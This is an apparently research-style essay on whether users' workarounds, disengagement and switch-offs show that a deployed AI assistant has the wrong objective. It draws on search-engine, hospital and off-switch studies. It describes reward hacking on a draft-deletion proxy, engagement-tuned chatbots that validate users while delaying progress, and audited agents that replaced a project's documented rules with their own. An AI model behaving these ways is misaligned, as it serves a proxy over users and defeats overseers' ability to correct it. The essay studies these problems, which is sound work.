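# User workarounds and avoidance as evidence of misalignment in deployed assistants

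## What avoidance is and what it might be a sign of

Developers of AI assistants need to know whether their assistants do what people want, but users who are served badly mostly don't tell them. Instead, these users leave, rephrase their requests, switch the feature off or ignore it. Developers can see some of this avoidance in their logs. It is harder to say whether avoidance can show that an assistant aims at the wrong thing, rather than that it is weak, slow, unfamiliar or simply unwanted.

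Suppose an office worker's mail program drafts a reply to every message she opens. In the first week she reads the drafts and deletes most of them. Then she stops opening the drafting panel except for routine mail. This is disengagement, which means ending a session early, using the assistant less, or leaving it for good. It appears in the log as short sessions and, after a while, fewer of them. When she has to refuse a supplier, she finds that the assistant writes something usable if she pretends the supplier is an old friend who hates long emails. This is a workaround, an informal practice outside the system's intended use that lets a user get the task done despite the system. It leaves an odd prompt in the log. If she had pasted the supplier's message into a rival chatbot instead, the log would show only a reply that she seems to have written herself. In the third week she turns drafting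 off. Disabling a feature leaves the clearest trace, a dated settings change, but the log doesn't show why she did it.

Suppose an employer requires staff to use the assistant and counts how often they do. An employee may accept each draft, delete it and write her own. This is quiet non-compliance, which means ignoring a system, or only appearing to use it, without saying so. Ignoring the system leaves nothing in the log. Appearing to use it is worse, because it leaves a record of steady use.

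Workarounds and avoidance are different from overrides and good abandonment. An override is a user's decision, recorded by design, to reject a system's warning, suggestion or action. Good abandonment is leaving without further action because the need has been met. For example, a worker might glance at a draft, remember what she had to say, and close the panel. Her log entry would look the same as that of someone who closed it in disgust.

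The word "workaround" has a longer history in hospitals than in AI. The standard definition, "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow", comes from an ethnographic study by Kobayashi, Fussell and Xiao (2005), *Work coordination, workflow, and workarounds in a medical context*. Some workarounds are not so temporary. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) found eleven that had survived two years after a Dutch hospital installed its records system. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, of which only 17 defined the term. Its own definition covers behaviour that gets round a hindrance, "evident or perceived", to reach a goal. A workaround can therefore occur where there is no real obstacle, because the user may have misread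 a setting or never learned a command. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory also described workarounds as symptoms of a real or perceived obstacle, but still considered them worth reporting for the information they provide.

### Silence and complaint

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is what developers infer about quality from things users do or say in passing, such as clicking, skipping, deleting or retyping. Researchers classify corrections differently. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts them as explicit, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) counts typed corrections as implicit, along with rephrasing a request, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for missing information. Treating corrections as implicit is more useful here, because nobody asked the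 user for them. Pushback is a user's correction, rejection or report of failure in reply to an assistant's work.

Users rarely give explicit feedback. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 clicks on the dislike button across 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese assistant, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a coding chatbot rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6 per cent) over nine weeks, while the researchers could estimate sentiment from the users' own words in about two-thirds of conversations. Drawing on organisational psychology, Sharma and colleagues argue that feedback is scarce because people give it in detail only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, time and social awkwardness.

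Behavioural signals are plentiful, but Hong and colleagues warn that they are ambiguous. Someone who shares an answer may be pleased with it or may be preparing to complain about it. After some failures, called invisible failures, the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong, perhaps because she never noticed.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of the choice between leaving and complaining. When a product or organisation declines, people can leave (exit) or try to get it repaired by saying what is wrong (voice). Management learns from exit that something is wrong, but little about what. Voice provides the reasons, but it takes effort and sometimes leads to reprisal. Exit can also weaken voice, because when the parents who care most about quality move their children out of a failing school, the school loses the people best able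 to explain the failure. Similarly, an assistant's log can come to overrepresent people who are content and people who have no alternative. Disengagement and disabling are forms of exit, and pushback is voice. Quiet non-compliance fits neither category. Later scholars of employment added "neglect" and "toleration" to Hirschman's scheme to cover people who stay, see the problem and keep quiet.

In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the term "disuse" for the neglect or underuse of automation, alongside "misuse" for relying on it too much. Later work on automated aids defined disuse more narrowly as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would improve the result. In that strict sense, disuse is the operator's mistake and is not evidence against the aid. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, which can be frequent even when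 the detector is good and its purpose is right. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every thousand cases, and an alarm catches 95 per cent of real faults but also goes off in 5 per cent of normal cases. Fewer than 2 in 100 alarms will then be true, and a sensible person may well start ignoring them.

### Wrong aim or poor shot

A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its users or developers want from it. In a capability failure, the system pursues the right thing but lacks the skill or information to achieve it. "Pursue" here doesn't imply an inner wish. The evidence for a system's objective can be the quantity developers trained it to increase, or a consistent direction in its behavior.

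Many writers use "misalignment" more broadly. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, calls a system misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what developers or users intended. One of its examples is a model that misunderstands the context and advises walking to a car wash, which is probably a capability failure on the narrower definition. The broad usage would also make the question here trivial, because any bad answer that drove a user away would count as misalignment by definition.

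Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that if people reconstruct the intention after seeing the result, they can call almost any bad result "unintended", and misalignment becomes an untestable catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable beforehand, and concludes that the target must be fixed in advance. A harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. The same applies to avoidance, which is also an outcome. But the argument leaves open whether avoidance could be evidence of misalignment, as a cough is evidence of pneumonia without proving it.

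Most everyday misalignment comes through a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers train or tune a system to increase as a stand-in for what they want. Every trained assistant has a proxy, which is not a fault in itself. Problems begin when increasing the proxy does not produce what the developers want.

An early email assistant shows how hard it can be to tell a bad proxy from a lack of skill. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes a prototype of Smart Reply, a feature that offers short answers to incoming mail. The prototype kept offering "I love you" in response to seemingly anything. Its engineers had trained a neural network to predict likely replies, "I love you" is a very common reply, and the system leaned on it as a safe bet when unsure. One can call this a proxy failure, because likelihood stood in for usefulness and the two parted. One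 can equally call it a capability failure, because a network better at reading the message would have been unsure less often. The repair tells somewhat for the proxy. Instead of judging a reply *r* to a message *m* by its probability P(*r* | *m*) alone, the team adjusted for how common the reply is in general, roughly

P(*r* | *m*) / P(*r*).

That changes what counts as a good reply without teaching the network anything new about the mail. *Computer, respond to this email*, Google's customer announcement of the feature, credited feedback from Google employees with the fix and added that the replies people choose, or don't choose, help improve later suggestions. So the employees' reaction revealed a fault, but identifying the kind of fault required analyzing the training target.

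The rate at which users delete drafts can also become a proxy. If developers train an assistant to lower that rate, it may learn to write better drafts, or it may learn to offer drafts only where "Thanks" will do. The second outcome would be reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It would also be signal suppression if it lowered the measured rate of bad reactions without lowering the rate of failures.

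With access to the work, investigators can sometimes separate the two kinds of failure. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audited 100 failed runs by AI agents built on twelve models. In 72 runs, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required, and in 25 of those it replaced a rule documented by the project with its own and defended the replacement. Another 24 runs collapsed, with faults such as malformed commands or resubmitting the same file unchanged. The paper treats the near-zero scores of small models as a capability floor, below which the question of alignment doesn't arise. The distinction is less clear in 21 runs where the agent's own test printed the violation but the agent made no edit afterward, which could be due to a wrong aim or incompetence. A customer who received only the finished work would have had reason to discard it in all 100 cases.

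A wrong objective should push an assistant's errors in a steady direction, but steady errors are weak evidence of a wrong objective on their own, because a system that can't do long division will also fail the same way every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systematically pursuing an unintended goal from taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. Across the tasks and frontier models measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Incoherent failures would also drive users away.

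### Whose objective

When an objective is wrong, it is wrong for a particular party. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI agent, its user, its developer and society) in which a system may favour one party at another's expense. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

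Suppose an office worker uses an assistant to draft replies to a supplier. She wants a short reply, her employer wants a legal notice under every external message, the developer wants her to renew the subscription, and the supplier wants a straight answer. If she deletes the notice from every draft, this is good evidence of a conflict between her and her employer, but the assistant may be doing exactly what her employer asked.

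Users sometimes work around a system because it protects someone else. Boonstra and colleagues describe how more than 80 employees of the Haga Hospital in The Hague bypassed the access rules for a well-known patient's medical file. The Dutch data protection authority fined the hospital €460,000 in 2019. If every workaround counted as evidence against the software, this case would have supported removing the patient's privacy protections.

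The opposite error is to assume that an assistant is aligned because users don't avoid it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, discusses a form of misalignment that Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling described in 2025, in which a system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. Lange argues that leaving the assistant or adjusting its settings gives users little protection, because they cannot see the training data, the evaluations or the plans for revision. The developer has a conflict of loyalty when engagement or retention shapes the training. An assistant tuned to hold attention could have the wrong objective for its user and still produce hardly any avoidance.

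### The question in testable form

Once a party has been named and a target fixed beforehand, the question is whether avoidance raises the probability that the system has a wrong objective for that party, by how much, and compared with which rival explanation. Let *A* be the observed avoidance, *W* a wrong objective and *R* one particular rival. Avoidance favours *W* over *R* only if P(*A* | *W*) is greater than P(*A* | *R*), and the ratio between them measures how strongly. The answer can depend on the choice of *R*. For example, users may delete drafts far more often when the system has a wrong objective than when it works well, but no more often than when it has the right objective and writes badly.

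The office worker's behaviour has several possible explanations other than misalignment. The drafts may contain mistakes that a stronger model would not make, or checking them may take longer than writing. She may not have found the setting for tone, or she may like writing her own letters. She may have needed only a quick look at the draft, or the text she keeps deleting may be there to protect someone else. Workarounds in hospitals also have varied causes. In *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017) identified fifteen reasons for workarounds and traced only four to the technology. The others related to people, tasks and the organisation.

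Counting deletions is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Researchers also need a second source of information about the same events, such as the user's stated satisfaction, an expert's verdict on whether the rejected advice was right, or a deliberate change to the training target with everything else held constant.

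## Theory: when avoidance points to a wrong objective

People leave an assistant when something better is available and getting to it is worth the trouble. Let *V* be the assistant's value to a user, *B* the value she expects from her best alternative, and *k* the cost of switching, counting money, effort and relearning. She leaves when

*V* < *B* − *k*.

The alternative can be a rival assistant, a colleague or her own typing. Suppose the office worker values the drafts at 5, writing her own letters at 7, and the bother of changing her routine at 3. She stays, because switching is worth only 4 to her after subtracting the bother. She would leave if the drafts got worse and their value fell to 3. She would also leave if a rival assistant worth 9 became available, or if an update added a one-click off switch and cut the bother to 1. Her departure would look the same in the log in all three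 cases, but only in the first would a change in the drafts have caused it.

### Alternatives, habit and lock-in

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, built a model of this kind for search engines and tested it in a field experiment. In their version, people can be wrong about *B* if they have never tried the alternative, and some people never reconsider at all. If a fraction φ never reconsiders, the share of users who leave is

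(1 − φ) × P(*V* < *B* − *k*).

Nearly all of the 1,461 American desktop users who completed the experiment started on Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a default search engine and walked them through the settings, only 1.2 per cent moved to Bing, so the effort of changing the settings had kept almost nobody on Google. The researchers also offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks and then choose freely. Of those who switched, 33 per cent kept Bing, and most of those who kept it and answered a later survey said it was better than they had expected. They had stayed with Google partly because they underrated Bing.

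Another group accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two days and received no further instructions. Two months later, 46 per cent of them were still using Bing. In the exit survey, 42 per cent of those who stayed said it was because they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users are persistently inattentive.

In one experiment, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. Users rated the results as worse, yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, which is consistent with anything from no effect to a 9-point drop. Search engines are not assistants, but if people can notice a deliberate deterioration and mostly stay, a low rate of leaving is weak evidence that a system serves them well.

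Assistants may be easier to leave. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed chatbot users recruited largely from technology forums and found that 82 per cent had used two or more assistants in the past six months. These people can send their legal questions to one assistant and their code to another without quitting either, so the mix of tasks an assistant receives may be better evidence of avoidance than the number of accounts it loses. Habit matters here too. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor, although people who switch may be harder to please.

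Use of a model can also fall when a competitor releases a new one, even if the older model hasn't changed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where applications buy access to language models, and found that some new models mainly attract new users while others mainly take demand from existing models.

Lock-in has the opposite effect. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how switching costs and network effects can bind customers to an early choice even after a supplier becomes less efficient. An assistant that holds a company's documents and is built into its mail program has a large *k*, so unhappy users will work around it instead of leaving. If every rival company trains its assistant toward the same faulty proxy, *B* is also low, and users may have no better assistant to switch to.

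### Updating on a switch-off rate

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation on several competing explanations. For explanations *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, and observed avoidance *A*,

P(*H*ᵢ | *A*) = P(*A* | *H*ᵢ) P(*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ P(*A* | *H*ⱼ) P(*H*ⱼ).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 per cent of users switch off a drafting feature. Before seeing this rate, an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the main problem is a wrong objective, a 30 per cent chance that it is a capability failure and a 60 per cent chance that it is poor fit, meaning the feature is slow, unfamiliar, expensive or unwanted. She judges that the probability of a switch-off rate like this is 0.6 under a wrong objective, 0.5 under a capability failure and 0.3 under poor fit.

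| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the 20% rate | After the rate | Probability of the clustering | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong objective | 10% | 0.6 | 15% | 0.8 | 42% |
| Capability failure | 30% | 0.5 | 38% | 0.2 | 26% |
| Poor fit or cost | 60% | 0.3 | 46% | 0.2 | 32% |

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to 0.39. The probability of a wrong objective rises to 0.06 / 0.39, or about 15 per cent. The increase is small because bad drafts are almost as likely to drive people away as misdirected ones. Even if a wrong objective were certain to produce the 20 per cent rate, its probability would rise only to about 23 per cent.

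She then finds that the switch-offs cluster in the kinds of task where the proxy and the user's interest diverge. She gives this a probability of 0.8 under a wrong objective and 0.2 under each of the other explanations. The products become 0.048, 0.03 and 0.036, which raises the probability of a wrong objective to about 42 per cent, a much larger change than the amount of avoidance produced.

That jump is sensitive to her likelihoods, though. Tasks where the proxy goes wrong may also be harder than average, and then a weak assistant would fail in the same places. If the clustering had a probability of 0.6 under capability failure, the probability of a wrong objective would reach only about 28 per cent. Her likelihoods for the clustering must also take the overall rate as given, or she would count the same fact twice.

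### What the user thought she was choosing between

Estimating those likelihoods requires an account of how people choose. Roboticists need one too when they infer a person's goals from her actions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating many kinds of human behaviour, including switching a machine off, as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, which may be implicit.

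Let *r* be a reward function, which assigns a number to each course of behaviour by the machine according to how much the person wants it. Let *C* be the set of options open to her. A "grounding function" ψ translates each option into the machine behaviour that would follow from it. The probability that she picks option *c*\* is then

P(*c*\* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*\*))) / Σ exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*))), with the sum running over every *c* in *C*.

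β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. When β is zero, she picks at random, and when it is large, she almost always picks the best option. We can put the probability of her choice into Bayes' rule and use the choice as evidence about *r*.

A person with an off switch can press it, which keeps the machine where it is, or do nothing, which lets the machine go on to its next action. A press is therefore evidence that she prefers a stationary machine to what it was about to do, but not evidence about why it was about to do it. She would stop a robot from rolling toward the rug whether its designers never told it that rugs matter or its camera misjudged the edge.

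The set *C* has to consist of the options the office worker believed she had. Suppose she switches drafting off, and the developer wonders whether she wants no drafts or just shorter ones. Say switching off is worth 0 to her and keeping the long drafts is worth −2. A setting for short drafts would be worth 2 if she wants short drafts and −2 if she wants none. If she knows about all three options and β is 1, she switches off with probability 0.79 if she wants no drafts and 0.12 if she wants short ones, so her click is nearly seven times as likely in the first case. But if she never found the length setting, she was choosing only between off and long drafts. The probability is then 0.88 in both cases, so the developer can't learn from the click which she wants.

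*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues also simulated people and robots in small grid worlds containing lava. The mistakes were often harmless, since a robot with a somewhat wrong belief about the person can still choose the right route. In the worst cases, though, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Developers make the same mistake when they count a hidden setting, or a rival product that the employer forbids, among a user's options.

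Users can also choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, and Jeon and colleagues call this decision a "meta-choice" that is itself informative. If the office worker used to edit the drafts and knew that she could ask for changes, her switching the assistant off is stronger evidence of a problem than a newcomer doing the same. But the cause is still uncertain. She may have stopped correcting the assistant because it kept pursuing something she didn't want, or because it wasn't capable enough to act on her corrections.

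### When switching off is informative

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, approached the matter from the machine's side and asked when a machine would have reason to leave its off switch working. In their game a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. The robot's aim is to do well by the human. If π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting is

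Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when it is good for her and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 4 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −6. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, because she will block the action if it is bad. The difference, 1.8, is the value of the information in her decision.

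Human error reduces the gain from waiting. If the human decides wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 1.88 and the gain falls to 0.88. If she is wrong about 39 per cent of the time, the gain disappears, and beyond that the robot would serve her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not give the child an off switch.

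They model error more gently than my fixed rate would, with mistakes becoming rarer as the stakes rise.

 For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the human's probability of allowing an action rises with its value to her. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the off switch at random. The other term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track what is good for her. The slope also matters when interpreting a log of switch-offs, because if users switch off good actions about as often as bad ones, even a very long log contains no information about the objective.

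A rational user can also block good actions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and a machine that know different things. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If she has the old version, suitable code is worth 3 to her and unsuitable code is worth −5, because it crashes the computer. The two are equally likely, so if the assistant always asks permission, running the code is worth −1 on average and she refuses every time. Half of those refusals block code that would have worked, so an investigator who took each refusal to mean that the assistant had proposed a bad action would be wrong half the time.

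The game also assumes that the machine is already trying to serve the human but is unsure how. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is only boundedly rational, this uncertainty is necessary for the machine to keep its off switch. An assistant trained to maximize a fixed proxy may not have this uncertainty. A later section covers systems that learn to prevent interruption. The narrower result that carries over to deployed assistants is that a switch-off is informative to the extent that the user can tell good from bad and acts on that judgment.

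### Use that rises while welfare falls

Users can sometimes tell good from bad but fail to act on it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will take it away. They model a user of post and video feeds as having an impulsive part and a thoughtful part, and they count the thoughtful part's preferences as her real ones.

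After each item, the user still has an appetite for more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, which they call "moreishness", impulse carries her on to the next item whether she wants it or not. Each item she wants is worth *v*, and the time it takes would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. Her expected session length and welfare are then

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*).

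The 1/(1 − *q*) items are the ones she wanted, and each leaves her better off by *v* − 1. The *p*/(1 − *p*) items come after she has had enough, and each costs her 1. Her thoughtful part decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative. With *v* at 2 and *q* at 0.5, raising moreishness has this effect:

| Moreishness *p* | Expected session length | Expected welfare |
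| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 (she has quit) | 0 |

Her use doubles while her welfare drops to zero, and then she quits "cold turkey". A developer watching only session length would see what looked like steady improvement, then an unexplained collapse. The developer also couldn't tell whether the rise came from moreishness or from better content. With no moreishness and *q* at 0.75, sessions also last 4 items on average, but her welfare is 4 instead of 0.

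In this model, the platform wants to make its users happy but mistakenly treats time spent as a measure of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement can diverge from welfare for reasons other than moreishness. Content can hold people longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that needs four exchanges to answer a simple question would have the same fault.

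They suggest several ways for a platform to find out which kind of growth it has. It can survey people after sessions and check whether satisfaction rises with length. It can track how many people visit as well as how long they stay, since longer sessions among fewer users are a bad sign. It can also suggest a break. People who are enjoying themselves will mostly carry on, so if many leave, that suggests impulse was keeping them there.

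*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who leave on purpose to change what the algorithm offers them. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying real progress. Suppose the validating style holds a user for 30 minutes and a more useful style would hold her for 10. An algorithm that maximises time will choose the validating style unless she refuses it more than two-thirds of the time, and each time she refuses, she loses whatever good that conversation would have done. Only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile. Shirali shows that a signal requiring a little effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, makes it much easier for users to steer the algorithm.

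People do behave strategically in practice. In a lab experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants changed their behaviour when they thought it would improve their recommendations, and that some did so to hide information from the algorithm. So a user who abandons a decent answer may be trying to influence later answers.

### Tests that separate the explanations

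Each explanation predicts something different about what happens to avoidance when conditions change.

| Question | Wrong objective | Capability failure | Poor fit or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does avoidance fall with a stronger model trained toward the same target? | Little, or it rises | Yes | Little |
| Where does it cluster? | Where the proxy and the user's interest diverge | On difficult requests | Around particular people, prices or workplaces |
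| Does it survive cheaper switching and a fair trial? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| What do independent reviewers find? | Errors that favour the proxy | Errors that follow the limits of the system's skill | Mostly sound work |

To test for capability failure, a developer can give a random half of users a stronger model with the same training target. Comparing this year's users with last year's is not enough, because rival assistants also improve, so *B* rises along with *V*. Suppose the investigator in the invented example runs this test and switch-offs do not change. If that result has a probability of 0.7 under a wrong objective, 0.2 under capability failure and 0.6 under poor fit, the probability of a wrong objective rises from 42 to 55 per cent. Capability failure falls from 26 to 10 per cent, but poor fit rises slightly to 35 per cent, since a model that writes better doesn't help someone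 who likes writing her own letters. A fall in avoidance would be harder to interpret, because the stronger model may be serving people better or may have become harder to stop using.

For the clustering test, before looking at the log, the investigator has to name the proxy and list the requests where raising it would hurt the user. If she suspects that training rewarded long conversations, quick factual questions belong on the list. She should then compare them with requests of equal difficulty where a long conversation is useful, such as learning a new subject. Without that match, she has the same problem as in the 28 per cent version of the example. Outsiders often don't know the proxy, so they have to guess it from one batch of logs and test the guess on another.

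Making it easier to switch assistants mostly tests for poor fit. Easier leaving reveals people who stayed only because they were stuck, and easier return reveals people who left out of habit or a bad first impression. The search experiment suggests that an easier settings page is not enough, because people also need to try what they have been avoiding. If experienced users who have paid attention still avoid an assistant after a free and easy trial, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation. But they could be avoiding it because it is incompetent, so this test does little to distinguish a capability failure from a wrong objective.

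Users can't avoid an assistant because of a mistake they haven't noticed, so independent review is the only one of these tests that can find such failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents involving AI agents and found that in 152 of them an error was not detected before it affected later actions or people. Most often the error was in finished work that looked correct. These are reported incidents, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary use.

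Reviewers should therefore judge a random sample of sessions, including those where the user seemed content, without knowing which users left. If the rejected work was mostly sound, the problem is probably fit or cost. If the work was bad, they need to check whether its errors favor the proxy, for example by padding answers, and whether the system can do the task properly when the proxy isn't involved. They also need to see the files and instructions that the user and the assistant each had. Otherwise they may reject good work for the same reason as the user with the old operating system.

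## Search engines and voice assistants: behaviour checked against stated satisfaction

Developers of AI assistants inherited implicit feedback from web search. Search companies had logs of many queries and clicks but few user opinions, so they took a click as a sign that a result was good and trained their rankings on clicks. Researchers then checked such signals by asking people whether they were satisfied. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2005 study in which Fox and colleagues used a specially equipped browser to compare searchers' behaviour with their ratings. Clicks, reading time and how a session ended together predicted the ratings well. A click followed by at least 30 seconds of reading became a common marker of satisfaction.

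### A second query soon after the first

A click can be counted as a success even when the search has failed. In one of Hassan and colleagues' examples, someone searched for an accident in Greenfield, Minnesota, clicked a result, read for 36 seconds and then searched for a woman's death in a fatal accident there. The page was about an accident in 2010, but the searcher probably wanted one from the day before. Only the second query showed that the first search had failed.

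Hassan and colleagues proposed a rule that counts a search as disappointing if the person sends a similar query within five minutes. They measured similarity as the number of shared words divided by the length of the longer query, allowing for small spelling differences, and set the threshold at 0.35. If someone types "la map", gets a map of Los Angeles, and types "Louisiana map" a minute later, the queries share one word out of two, so their similarity is 0.5 and the rule marks the first search as a failure.

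To test the idea, they sampled pairs of consecutive queries from a week of a commercial search engine's logs in 2011. At least three judges looked at each pair, re-enacted the session and decided whether the searcher had been satisfied with the first result page. Other judges decided whether the second query was an attempt to improve on the first. The simple rule agreed with them about that 77 per cent of the time, and a trained classifier agreed 87 per cent of the time. On about 6,000 labelled pairs, the researchers then compared several ways of predicting satisfaction:

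| Evidence used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Any click | 38.9% |
| A click with at least 30 seconds of reading | 56.1% |
| Reformulation, as detected by the classifier | 79.2% |
| Reformulation and clicks together | 84.2% |

The published error rates imply that about six in ten of these searches failed, so guessing "failure" every time would have been right about 60 per cent of the time, more often than either click measure. Reformulation did much better. When it indicated a failure, the judges agreed 98 per cent of the time, but it caught only 68 per cent of the failures. Because the test used pairs of queries, it also left out everyone who stopped searching. In the full log, a third of queries were not followed by another.

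The accuracy figures are also somewhat circular. The judges saw the second query when they decided whether the first had satisfied the searcher, so they may have relied on the same clue as the classifier.

In a separate set of 7,628 search tasks, 218 people rated their satisfaction as they finished each one. They were satisfied with 90 per cent of the tasks that took one query, 81 per cent of those that took two and 71 per cent of those that took five, so most people who had to try again still got what they wanted. Among tasks of up to five queries, 49 per cent of the unsatisfactory ones took more than one query, compared with 29 per cent of the satisfactory ones. Unsatisfactory tasks were therefore only about 1.7 times as likely to take more than one query.

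The wording and timing of later queries help to distinguish failed tasks from successful ones. In failed tasks, people repeated much the same query, on average 73 seconds apart. In successful tasks, they waited an average of 91 seconds and often used a term they had just learned from a result. However, someone looking up the heights of several celebrities would also send many similar queries in quick succession, and be happy with every answer. People also rephrase requests to chatbots for more than one reason.

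### Leaving without a click

Search researchers at first treated abandonment, a search with no click, as a failure, and some designed ranking methods to reduce it. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, argued that this was a mistake because search engines had begun to show weather reports, exchange rates and phone numbers on the results page.

Researchers at Google sampled queries that were followed by no click and no further query within 24 hours. The American sample had 400 queries from phones and 400 from computers. The researchers first asked whether an ideal results page could have met the need behind each query, and answered yes or maybe for 54.8 per cent of the mobile queries and 31.8 per cent of the desktop ones. They then checked whether the page Google returned had met it. The page for "1 USD in GBP" did because it gave the exchange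 rate, while the page for a query about the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport left out the fare. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) cites the resulting estimates that 36 per cent of abandoned mobile queries in the United States and 14.3 per cent of desktop ones were likely good, meaning that the results page itself met the need.

These are the researchers' guesses about what users needed, since they didn't ask any users. Li and colleagues describe how easily such guesses go wrong. One of them searched for "iupui", the name of a team in a basketball game he was watching. They would have classified him as trying to reach the university's website, a need that a results page can't satisfy. But he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and the results page told him.

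Misreading abandonment could also give a search engine the wrong objective. Suppose an engine adds a box that answers the question directly. Clicks fall and abandonment rises, even though users are better off. If the developers mistook this for dissatisfaction and trained the engine to reduce abandonment, it would learn to remove the box.

Diriye and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked people why they had abandoned searches, both in a retrospective survey and at the moment of abandonment. Satisfaction was a common reason, and one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Abualsaud's later thesis on abandoned searches gives a fuller breakdown of the answers, which came from 186 people at Microsoft. Dissatisfaction accounted for 41 per cent of abandonments, satisfaction for 31 per cent and neither for 27 per cent. That 27 per cent is higher than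 one in five, but it includes 10 points of unspecified "other" reasons and 13 points from people who had thought of a better query before looking at the results. On this breakdown, counting every abandoned search as a failure would have been wrong more than half the time.

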